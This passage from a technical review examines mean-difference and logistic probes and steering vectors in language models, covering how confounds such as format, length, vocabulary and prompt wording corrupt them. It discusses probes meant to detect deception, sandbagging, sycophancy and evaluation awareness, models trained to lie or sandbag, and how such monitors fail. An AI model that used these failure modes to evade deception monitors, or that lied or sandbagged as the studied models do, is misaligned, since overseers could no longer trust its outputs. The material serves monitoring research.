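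Several choices limit the comparison. Bajwa and Poesio chose the detection and steering layers by how well the mean difference performed there, which may favour it. They never steered with the last-token mean difference, the best sycophancy detector. Each rating averages only 24 replies, and they didn't compare the judge's scores with human ones. All steering started from examples without the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test whether subtracting a direction would stop an already deceptive model from deceiving, as a safety application would need it to.

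### Logistic directions can steer too

Herbster and colleagues got large effects by steering with logistic weights. A malicious system prompt lowered Llama's honesty score, as rated by another model, from 93 to 24 out of 100. Adding the logistic direction at every token raised it to 75. It also raised the compassion score from 25 to 78, compared with 81 under the benign prompt. The logistic directions were on average 20 degrees or less from d, so the mean difference would probably have worked about as well. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic directions may have done worse because they were further from d, or because calibration made them short.

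Balp-Straffon and colleagues used vectors of fixed length and still found that better separation didn't mean better steering. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the system prompt in four types of conflict, counting only coherent replies. Without steering, the model did so 13% of the time. Steering with the discriminant, which separated these data best, raised the rate to 16% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of the logistic directions from the four types raised it to 53%.

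At a steering strength where each of the four directions alone produced between 11% and 26% compliance, their average produced 40%. Averaging keeps what the four probes have in common and cancels much of what is particular to each, somewhat as a class mean averages out differences between texts. The average still failed in two of the eight combinations of conflict and role, for example when the developer wanted one particular output format and the user wanted the other. The researchers didn't steer with the plain mean difference, so we don't know whether it would have worked better than the averaged logistic direction.

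### Unpenalized probes that decode well and steer nothing

Emneby and colleagues tested how the penalty affects steering. Their probes predict continuous quantities rather than two classes, so the counterpart of the mean difference is the direction of covariance between the activations and the target, which the probes approach as the penalty grows.

One of their tests uses a small transformer with activations of 64 numbers, trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The probe reads the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the three states. Since the researchers know the process exactly, they can calculate how the model's predictions should change when they edit these probabilities. The other test uses the birth-year probes in Llama-2-7B. They take the activation for one person's name, replace its component along the probe direction with the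 component from another person's name, and check whether the predicted decade of birth moves to the second person's.

They compared an unpenalized probe, a ridge probe and a direction trained directly on the results of interventions. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Direction | Toy model, reading | Toy model, steering | Birth year, reading | Birth year, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
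| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The unpenalized probes read the target best but steered worst. For birth year, a steering error of 13.7 is the same as making no edit. The ridge probes had an advantage because the researchers chose their penalty by steering error. But they chose from about a dozen probes trained only to read the target, and the chosen ones were 26 and 29 degrees from the directions trained on interventions, compared with 85 and 90 degrees for the unpenalized probes.

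The unpenalized probes put their weight on directions along which activations hardly vary. In the toy model, 91.5% of the squared weight fell on one such direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. A large weight on such a direction lets a tiny edit change the probe's score by the desired amount, just as the earlier calibration gives a short vector to a probe far from d. The rest of the model barely responds to an edit that small. To check whether some combination of these directions still mattered in Llama, Emneby and colleagues trained an intervention on the 100 components with the largest unpenalized weights, and they found no effective direction among them.

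Testing on held-out data doesn't reliably reveal the problem. On new birth-year prompts, the unpenalized probe had a higher reading error than the ridge probe. On held-out sequences in the toy model, the unpenalized probe's error was still about ten times lower than the ridge probe's, yet steering with it had no effect. A developer who chooses the penalty by detection alone could therefore end up with a direction that doesn't steer the model.

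In the birth-year test, increasing the penalty improved steering up to a point, then made it worse. Chance covariance may be the reason. The activations' largest component has a standard deviation of 160. With 8,000 prompts and a standardized target, its covariance with birth year would typically be about 160/√8,000 = 1.8 even if the two were unrelated. The best ridge direction has a standard deviation of about 2, so its covariance with birth year can't exceed about 2. Without division by the variance, noise from the largest component could be as strong as the real signal. Very high-variance directions can therefore distort a mean difference, whereas an unpenalized probe is vulnerable to very low-variance ones.

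### The worst-case argument for editing along d

EleutherAI offers a theoretical reason to steer with the mean difference when we don't know how the model reads a concept. Suppose a later part of the model computes β · x plus a constant, where x is the activation and β is unknown. Adding a unit vector u to x changes this number by u · β, and we want a u that is sure to raise it.

The argument assumes only that the model's readout would predict our labels better than a constant would. Then β · d must be positive, by the result in the section on class means. So β is a positive multiple of d plus a part perpendicular to d, and we can learn nothing about that part from the labels.

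- If u points along d, the second part drops out of u · β, and the change is positive for every permitted β.
- If u points anywhere else, some permitted β has a second part that opposes u strongly enough to make the change negative.

In the truth-and-length example, d = (1, 0) and the discriminant is (1, −0.9). If the model reads the concept with β = (1, 2), adding d raises its readout by 1, but adding the discriminant changes it by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Subtracting the second coordinate helps detect truth on the training data, but it lowers this readout when steering should raise it.

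The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, not its size. If β is almost at right angles to d, the mean difference has almost no effect, and another direction could work far better. The guarantee also assumes a linear readout, but the layers after the edit are nonlinear. The worst case allows every possible β, including ones no trained model would have. With more information about β, it could be possible to choose a better direction, and if β were known exactly, the best direction would be β itself.

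### Successful steering does not show that the model uses d

The worst-case argument applies equally to a confound. If the deceptive training texts are longer, d has a component for length, and a part of the model that reads only length can satisfy β · d > 0. Adding d would then raise the readout for length. The argument holds even if the labels don't match the concept the model reads, so a successful edit doesn't show which concept it changed.

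Marks and Tegmark computed a mean difference from nonfactual text in which the last token was either the most probable continuation or the hundredth most probable. This direction classified truth badly, with accuracy below chance on some datasets. Yet in the 13-billion-parameter model, its normalized effects on the Spanish statements were 0.70 and 0.54, larger than those of any logistic truth direction on the same task. On these statements, truth and the probability of the text had a correlation of 0.95 in LLaMA-2-70B, so moving an activation towards probable text may also have moved it towards "true".

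An edit can also produce an effect through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Emneby and colleagues cite an earlier warning that pushing activations to values that never occur naturally can trigger such pathways. They tried to avoid this by copying values from real prompts. Adding several multiples of a vector at every token doesn't ensure that activations stay within their normal range, and the drop in coherence in Bajwa and Poesio's experiment suggests that their largest edits pushed activations outside it.

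Steering can also succeed because of how researchers chose the examples. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas computed a direction by averaging the activations that had produced the right answer when copied, then subtracting half the average of those that had not. Rotating the prompt's last activation towards this direction raised Llama's accuracy without written reasoning from 46% to 85%. But they had selected the first group of activations because they produced the right answer, so the average may simply contain that answer. When they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

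A direction can detect a property well and steer badly. Ying and colleagues extracted a truth direction that worked across all their domains, and others specific to single domains. They added each to Llama-3.1-8B's activations and measured the difference in log-probability between correct and wrong answers on 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the questions were all factual, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophantic lies. One possible explanation is that the general direction is a mixture of several narrower ones, and that the model never uses this mixture even though a probe can read it.

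A separate test is to remove a direction and check whether the behaviour disappears, which shows whether the model needs that direction. But d may combine several properties, and this test can't show which of them mattered unless the texts used to compute the two averages differ in only one property.

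## How differences between two datasets enter the probe

The mean difference d contains one term for every property whose average differs between the two sets of texts. To see this, suppose an activation x is a sum of features, each multiplied by a fixed direction:

x = v₀ + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here fₖ measures how much of property k a text has, vₖ is the direction along which the model represents that property, and v₀ is the part common to all texts. Taking averages changes the fₖ and leaves the directions alone, so subtracting the class averages gives

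d = Δ₁v₁ + Δ₂v₂ + …

where Δₖ is the average of fₖ in the positive class minus its average in the negative class. The common part v₀ cancels, and so does every property with the same average in both classes.

The length of each term is the size of the imbalance times the length of the direction, so a feature with a small imbalance can contribute more to the mean difference d than the concept does if its direction is long enough. Suppose every text in the positive class is a lie, every text in the negative class is honest, and 60% of the lies and 40% of the honest texts are formal. If the direction for lying has length 1 and the direction for formality has length 10, lying contributes a vector of length 1 × 1 = 1 to d, and formality contributes one of length 0.2 × 10 = 2.

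Balancing each property separately may not be enough, because a model can also represent combinations of properties. For instance, two datasets could have the same mix of topics and of lengths, while only one contains long medical texts. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) writes activations as a mean plus terms for each of three variables, A, B and C, and for their combinations. The terms for A, B and C alone average to zero over all cases with the same value of B − A, so they drop out of the steering vectors computed from these averages, but terms for combinations can remain.

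A balanced property can still affect the score. It contributes nothing to d, but if its direction isn't at right angles to d, a text with more of the property gets a different score. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls such directions entangled and cites gender and profession in word embeddings, where moving from "man" to "woman" also moves "programmer" towards "homemaker".

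Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tried to recover the terms of a real mean difference. Their positive texts came from biomedical research questions and their negative texts from general instructions. They paired each token's activation in the medical set with a similar one from the general set and took the difference. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from about four of 16 learned directions. To interpret a direction, they added it to the model's activations and asked another language model what had changed in the replies.

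In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers kept four directions, which they labelled clinical treatment terms, references to research studies, immunology terms, and frequent use of the word "patients". A mean-difference probe intended for medical content would include all four. When the researchers steered 128 replies with the full mean difference, the descriptions of the changes had an average similarity of 0.14, compared with 0.41 for the separate directions.

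One term can also dominate the mean difference. For unsafe and safe answers in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the mean difference mostly produced text about cyberattacks, although the unsafe answers also covered explosives, human trafficking and misinformation. The method is less suited to finding dataset artifacts, because its filter discards directions that the judging models rate as irrelevant to the positive dataset. For example, the filter would probably have discarded a difference in punctuation between the two sources.

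### What matched pairs cancel

If two texts form a matched pair, the difference between their activations is the sum over k of (fₖ⁺ − fₖ⁻)vₖ, where + and − mark the positive and negative members of the pair. Every property the two texts share cancels, including ones the researchers never thought of. Pairing also removes chance imbalances. With 100 unrelated texts per class, the class averages of a property with standard deviation 1 typically differ by about √(2/100) = 0.14, even if the property has nothing to do with the label. If the members of each pair have the same amount of the property, the averages are equal.

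Pairing helps the mean difference only through how researchers choose or write the texts. The average of the pair differences equals the difference between the class averages, so subtracting pair by pair gives the same d as ignoring the pairs. A trained probe can also benefit from the subtraction itself. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) shows that taking differences within pairs shrinks the variance in every direction except the one that separates the pair, in the ideal case to zero. This removes shared variation that could turn the trained weights away from d.

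d contains the concept and anything else that differs consistently within the pairs. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, only the opening instruction differs, so the mean difference includes everything that instruction changes in the reply's activations. That could be a representation of an intent to deceive, or just a trace of the word "deceptive" earlier in the text.

### The same texts in different prompts

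Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much of a mean difference comes from the wording of such instructions. He wrote six prompts that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then placed the same task texts in each. Pairing every evaluation prompt with every ordinary-use prompt gives 36 mean differences per model, each of which is supposed to represent evaluation awareness. He tested ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

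Directions computed from the same two prompts but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different prompts had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A direction computed from a single task text reached a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction, so adding more texts would not have made the directions from different prompts more similar. Reading only the last token instead of averaging over the prompt gave a similar result.

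The decomposition of d shows that the direction depends on both the evaluation prompt and the deployment prompt. One of Noël's deployment prompts describes a private chat, so subtracting it adds "not a private chat" to the direction. Another describes an agent halfway through a job, so subtracting it adds "not in the middle of a job". 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all prompts, 40% was specific to the evaluation prompt and 32% to the deployment prompt.

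These differences can change a study's conclusion. Noël tested each direction on the same 400 prompts and scored it by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, at the layer where that distance was largest. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the evaluation and deployment prompts. With the evaluation prompt fixed, changing the deployment prompt alone moved the correlation from −0.82 to 0.94. Two published studies had reported opposite trends with size, and both results fall within this range.

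The choice of test items explains little of the spread here, although a correlation over four models is normally very noisy. When Noël split the items in half, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78 across the 36 prompt combinations. The correlation with size was also sometimes positive and sometimes negative in two other model families, which had six and four models.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a similar finding for trained probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, trained about 2,000 deception probes with different pairs of instructions and tested them on fixed data. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. Averaging mean differences over many prompts would shrink the parts specific to each prompt but would keep anything the evaluation prompts all share,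 such as a more formal tone.

### Does logistic regression remove a confound?

Logistic regression can give a confound more or less weight than the mean difference does, depending largely on how clearly the model represents the concept.

Suppose one coordinate of an activation tracks the concept and averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. Another coordinate tracks a confound, coded as 1 or −1, that agrees with the concept in 90% of cases. The confound then averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the positive class and −0.8 in the negative class, so the difference in means is d = (2, 1.6). Within each class, the confound's variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Adding 0.01 for noise in the model's representation gives the second coordinate a variance of 0.37.

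If the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, the discriminant direction S⁻¹d divides each entry of d by the variance of that coordinate. When the model represents the concept with little noise, at a variance of 0.04, the concept's weight is 2/0.04 = 50 and the confound's is 1.6/0.37 ≈ 4.3, so the confound contributes little to the direction. Raising the concept's variance to 1 reduces its weight to 2, less than half the confound's.

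In a reversed test set, the confound agrees with the concept in only 10% of cases, so the difference between the class means is (2, −1.6). The table gives AUROCs calculated by treating the scores within each class as normally distributed.

| Concept variance | Probe | Weights | AUROC, data like the training set | AUROC, reversed test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | mean difference | (2, 1.6) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
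| 0.04 | discriminant | (50, 4.3) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | mean difference | (2, 1.6) | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 1 | discriminant | (2, 4.3) | 0.99 | 0.27 |

When the concept is noisy, the discriminant scores slightly better than the mean difference on ordinary held-out data, but it ranks the examples backwards on the reversed set. The mean difference still ranks them correctly there, though weakly.

Logistic regression would do somewhat better than the discriminant here, because a yes-or-no confound isn't normally distributed. It would give the confound a weight of about ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 instead of 4.3. In the noisy case, its AUROC on the reversed set would be about 0.54, close to chance and below the mean difference's 0.67 (computed for a yes-or-no confound).

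The mean difference does well on the reversed set only because the concept contributes more to d than the confound does. If the model represented the confound with a vector twice as long, d would be (2, 3.2), and the reversed class means would differ by (2, −3.2). The gap between the average scores would then be 4 − 10.24 = −6.24, so the mean difference would invert even with a clean concept. The discriminant would halve its weight on the stretched coordinate, so its AUROCs wouldn't change.

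*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes the case between the clean and noisy ones, in which both features have the same variance and the discriminant is parallel to d. Training then offers no protection beyond the mean difference. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, derive a general rule for a related regression problem, in which the concept determines the label up to some noise and the confound is a noisy copy of the label. The best linear predictor gives the concept this share of the weight:

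confound noise / (concept noise + confound noise)

where both noises are variances. With values of 0.04 for the concept and 0.37 for the confound, the concept's share is 90%. With 1 and 0.37, it is 27%. Unless the concept predicts the label perfectly, some weight always goes to the confound, because using both features lowers the training loss.

Real probes can show the same pattern. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that trained linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on properties that merely accompany the concept. Probes can also invert completely in practice. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on affirmative statements but had AUROCs near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10.

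### Adding counterexamples

If a confound agrees with the label too often, we can add examples where it disagrees until the confound is equally common in both classes. With 900 examples where it agrees and 100 where it disagrees, we need 800 more where it disagrees to bring its entry in d to zero. Marks and Tegmark used this approach by training on statements about cities together with their negations, so that properties that correlate with truth in opposite directions in the two sets would largely cancel.

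Adding counterexamples to only one class can make the mean difference worse. In *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, Levy (2024) built a lie detector for Mistral-7B from pairs of facts and lies. It flagged lies, but also fiction, correct reasoning and working code. To correct this, he also paired every lie with a piece of fiction, which served as the honest example.

A logistic-regression probe trained on both kinds of pair separated lies from facts and stopped flagging fiction. The mean difference could no longer tell lies from facts at all, and neither could Levy's original method, a probe based on the main direction of variation among the pair differences. He suggests that both methods picked up the large superficial differences between fiction and lies.

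An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose one coordinate tracks lying and another tracks literary style. Lies average (1, 0), facts (0, 0) and fiction (0, 10). The honest class is half facts and half fiction, so its mean is (0, 5) and d = (1, −5). Within each kind of text, the lying coordinate has a variance of 0.04 and the style coordinate has a variance of 1. Along d, ordinary variation in style outweighs the difference between lies and facts, so the mean difference separates them with an AUROC of only 0.56. The discriminant treats the spread between facts and fiction as variance within the honest class, so it gives style little weight. Its weights are (25, −0.4), and it separates lies from facts with an AUROC above 0.99.

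After the repair, the logistic probe still flagged reasoning and code, which the added examples didn't contain. The experiment used only 20 fiction prompts, and Levy judged most results from plots of the scores. But it shows a practical advantage of trained probes, which can use counterexamples even when these leave the classes unbalanced.

### When the concept and the confound never separate

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied how often two concepts occurred together. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject, and made positive sentiment more common in sentences about science. The performance of logistic probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B stayed about the same until the correlation reached 0.5, then fell. For two balanced yes-or-no properties, a correlation of 0.5 means they agree in 75% of cases. The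 90% agreement in the worked example corresponds to a correlation of 0.8.

Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, although in theory a couple of examples that break the correlation are enough. This is because training uses only activations and labels. If the concept and the confound agree on every example, their labels are identical, so training produces the same probe for both.

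The probe may still favour either the concept or the confound. If the confound in the worked example agrees with the concept every time, d becomes (2, 2), and the confound's variance within each class falls from 0.37 to 0.01, which is all noise. Even with a clean concept, the discriminant weights are now (50, 200). If the confound then always disagrees with the concept in a test set, the discriminant's AUROC is almost 0 and the mean difference's is 0.5. In the original example, the confound disagreed with the concept 10% of the time, which made it an unreliable predictor and kept its discriminant weight small.

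Jayabahu calls this situation perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so the correct answer isn't tied to a particular letter.

With an ally, the truth and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either. On rival trials they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

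After reinforcement learning, a Gemma-2-9B model lied on every rival trial. Averaged over three training runs, the ally-trained probe at the final layer had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on these trials, which makes it a nearly perfect detector of the required answer. The activations still represented the truth, since probes trained on ally and rival trials together reached an AUROC of 1.000 on them. These probes can't have relied only on the user's role and the required answer, because no linear combination of those two gives the true bit in all four cases.

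The mixed training set was about twice as large and included labelled lies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The bit was also in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tested a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie to rivals, mixed-trained probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which makes simple copying less likely. However, when this test was repeated, the model lied on only about half of the rival trials, and the ally-trained probe's inversion was much weaker (AUROC 0.374 at layer 40).

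Perfect overlap doesn't always make a probe invert. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In several of the models where the final-layer probe inverted, ally-trained probes at earlier layers reached an AUROC of 1.000. The training labels were equally ambiguous in all these cases, so the outcome depended on how the model represented the two properties at that layer.

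Ordinary validation can't show which property a probe detects. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B under a range of system prompts, using a probe retrained for each prompt and a single probe trained on one reference prompt. For one prompt, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. When both were tested on the same rival trials, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe had an AUROC of 0.986. Distinguishing the two probes required rival trials with known answers, and developers may not have such examples for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

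## Topic, length, format and vocabulary as confounds

Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, so any property that distinguishes the collections also distinguishes the classes. For example, Llorente-Saguer took harmful prompts from AdvBench, where every prompt ended in a full stop, and harmless ones from Alpaca, where about one in a thousand ended in punctuation. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed that punctuation from all prompts before computing any direction.

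A probe that had learned only the full stop would do almost perfectly on new prompts from these two collections. It would be at chance on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two other sets of harmful prompts, because none of their prompts ended in punctuation. With the punctuation stripped, the trained direction averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on both sets against Alpaca, compared with 0.99 on AdvBench, so it had learned something that the harmful sets share. The mean difference probably had too, because it lay close to the trained direction.

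### Format

Studies of reasoning often use a different benchmark for each kind of reasoning, and each benchmark has its own layout. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined what a probe learns from such data. They used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction, which means choosing the best explanation. LogiQA and ARC questions have four possible answers, while αNLI questions have two. They trained logistic regression probes on Qwen3-14B's activation at the last token of the prompt. All prompts ended with the same words, so information about the layout could reach that activation only through attention to earlier tokens.

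At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. A probe for the source benchmark was necessarily just as accurate, because the two sets of labels differ only in name. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the two benchmarks with four answer choices per question, so the number of choices can't be the only cue. The researchers also report that a classifier given only the number of choices was 33.3% accurate. It should have reached about 67% by identifying every αNLI question and guessing between the other two benchmarks, so something probably went wrong in that test.

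The main test used ridge regression to predict each activation from the source benchmark, the number of answers and the length of the model's response. The researchers subtracted this prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation, but accuracy would have fallen whatever the first probe had learned, because regressing out the source gives the three benchmarks almost the same average activation. A linear probe then has almost nothing left to separate them by. The new probe would still perform at chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly and the benchmarks had identical layouts.

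Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove real signal, and they suggest regressing out only the number of answers and the response length. That would help only partly, because the number of answers by itself identifies every αNLI question, so a two-way probe for abduction still could not beat a constant guess. Their other suggestion, comparing kinds of reasoning within LogiQA, is better because all questions there share a source and a layout.

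The study used mean differences only for steering. The researchers added the difference between two benchmarks' average activations while the model retried questions it had got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same length, and about a quarter of the random directions did at least as well. With at most 15 questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The study didn't test mean-difference probes for detection, but one trained on these data couldn't distinguish reasoning from source either, because the labels for the two are identical.

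*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varies format and context separately. Its first logistic probe, in Llama-3.1-8B, was trained to separate benchmark questions from users' opening messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the messages, so the study sampled messages to match the questions' length distribution. This left 1,076 prompts in each class.

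Another language model rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems that did not mention a test. Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of written dialogues, served as evaluation prompts in casual format. A second probe was trained on all four combinations of format and label, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

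| Prompts | Correct label | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Putting the messages into benchmark format raised the first probe's rate from 0% to 94.5%. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the layout left the rate near 0%, so the probe was responding to the template rather than to formal language. Length is an unlikely explanation, because the lengths were matched and so did not help distinguish the two classes.

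The paper concludes that the second probe learned the evaluation context, but the source of the prompts is still a confound. All the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, come from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts do. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the ShareGPT messages. One line of casual dialogue contains little sign of a test, so the first probe's 0% on these lines isn't clearly a mistake, and a probe that classes every such line as evaluation may be detecting its source or length.

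This study also used only trained probes. The result for the first probe should extend fairly directly to mean differences, because almost every pair of examples from the two classes differs in format, so d has a large format term. In the four-group design, that term would cancel if the groups were the same size, but the source term would remain.

Sometimes the label records only the format. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.998 in a vision-language model that operates web pages. The attacks were instructions in a visible overlay on the page, and the label recorded only whether the page had an overlay. The score therefore can't show that the model recognized the instructions as malicious.

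### Length

Classes can differ in length even when every text comes from the same model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers containing hallucinations, or made-up claims, tend to be longer than other answers and to vary more in length. Simple length statistics often detected hallucinations as well as or better than more sophisticated methods. A probe trained on such answers could do well by detecting only length.

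Pooling can make a text's activation depend on its length, even if no single token's activation represents length. Suppose the first token has a component of 100 that no other token has. After mean pooling, this component is 10 in a text of 10 tokens and 5 in a text of 20. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate, also depends on length, because the maximum tends to be higher when there are more values. For independent normally distributed values, the maximum averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean over 10 tokens and 2.2 over 40.

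Last-token pooling avoids both effects, but the last token's activation may still encode length. According to *How Much is Left?* (2026), language models linearly encode how much output they still have to write. So activations at the end of a prompt could differ between classes if one class usually gets longer answers. Response length could therefore be a confound in the Qwen3-14B study, even though the probe read the activations before the model wrote anything.

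The pooling method can change the mean difference a lot. In four instruction-following models, Llorente-Saguer computed the mean difference for harmful prompts at the last token, then projected it out of max-pooled activations from the same prompts and layer. The max-pooled mean difference kept 89% to 98% of its length, so the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.2 to 0.46. The results of a confound check with one pooling method may therefore not hold for another.

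*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a length effect in mean-difference probes. It used contrast pairs in which two copies of a claim differ only in the final token, Yes or No, so their activations are identical up to that token. If each copy has L tokens, the difference between their mean-pooled activations is the last-token difference divided by L. Measurements on 5,030 true and false statements matched this formula almost exactly.

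The two copies of each claim had the same length, but mean pooling divides by that length, L, so short claims have more influence on the mean difference. If the last-token differences are equally large, a claim of 5 tokens counts four times as much as one of 20. Removing the division raised the AUROC of mean-difference probes by 0.022 and lowered the share of statements labelled true from 66% to 55%. A control on permuted data, which should have averaged 0.5, averaged 0.474 with mean pooling and 0.498 at the final token.

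### Vocabulary

Some words are much more common in one class, either because of the subject or because whoever wrote the examples kept reusing them. With mean pooling, one such word in a 20-token prompt contributes a twentieth of the pooled activation. With max pooling, it alone can determine a coordinate's value. If the probe reads only the last token, the word's influence depends on how much information about it the model carries forward to that position.

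Classifiers that only count words, without using a language model, can do nearly as well as activation probes. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxicity and jailbreaks. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained a similar classifier on sycophantic replies. Its AUROCs were 0.84 and 0.88 on two sets of replies from Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.91 and 0.97 on replies from Gemma-3-12B. Activation probes scored only 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate the classes in these datasets, though a probe with the same AUROC might still be using something else.

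Researchers can test whether a probe depends on particular words by removing those words. *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) did this with trained linear probes for malicious intent in several language models. Removing highly predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

Removing words can also remove the concept. "How to build a bomb" is no longer a harmful request without its last word, so a perfect detector of intent should stop flagging it. But if the removal had only destroyed information, AUROC would have fallen towards 0.5. It fell below 0.10, which means the probe still separated the classes but ranked them in the wrong order.

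Removing predictive words can push a probe's AUROC below 0.5. Suppose these words add 5 to a malicious prompt's score and the rest of the prompt subtracts 1, while harmless prompts score 0. Malicious prompts then score 4 before the words are removed and −1 after, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The negative contribution could come from a property of malicious prompts or from the removal itself, which can leave broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. In both cases, the probe needed the removed words to rank the prompts correctly. The result doesn't show whether the model represents intent in some other way.

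A more informative test compares malicious and benign prompts that share vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* also includes this test and reports further weaknesses in ordinary probes. In a pilot study, training on such pairs made probes considerably more robust to them.

Another ICML 2026 paper, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tests linear probes that detect sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. It removes text that reveals the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asks for it or written reasoning that mentions it. This lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

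Whether the same objection applies here depends on how the filtering works. If researchers delete an instruction to sandbag before running the model, the model isn't prompted to sandbag, so the probe has no sandbagging to detect. If they only drop the instruction's tokens from the probe's input, the model can still follow the instruction, and activations at later tokens may carry information about it.

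The paper's experiment with model organisms (models trained to have a particular behaviour) largely avoids this problem, because these models show the behaviour without mentioning it. For bias, the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in unfiltered evaluations. For sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.51 compared with 0.89, so the probes were almost at chance on models that did sandbag. This is stronger evidence than deleting words provides, but a model may represent a trained habit differently from an instruction in its prompt, so part of the drop could come from distribution shift rather than the missing text.

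Neither paper's results are specific to mean differences, so we can only infer how they apply to mean-difference probes. Words that are more common in one class affect d, so these probes should also be vulnerable, though their performance could drop by more or less than in those papers.

Probes can also outperform word-based classifiers when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a query requires, then tested them on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes were 79% accurate on the property each query targeted, compared with about 62% for both a classifier based on short word sequences and one based on sentence embeddings (vectors meant to capture a sentence's meaning). The probes must therefore have used information that these two classifiers missed.

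### Topic

Topics differ between classes when researchers collect harmful prompts about subjects such as weapons and hacking, and harmless ones from general instructions. A topic affects many tokens in a text, so mean pooling preserves it while averaging out much of the variation between tokens.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a topic imbalance. They used ten concepts from AxBench and grouped the instructions into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. For each concept, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the average of all the class means from the concept's mean. This is a mean difference with several classes on the negative side.

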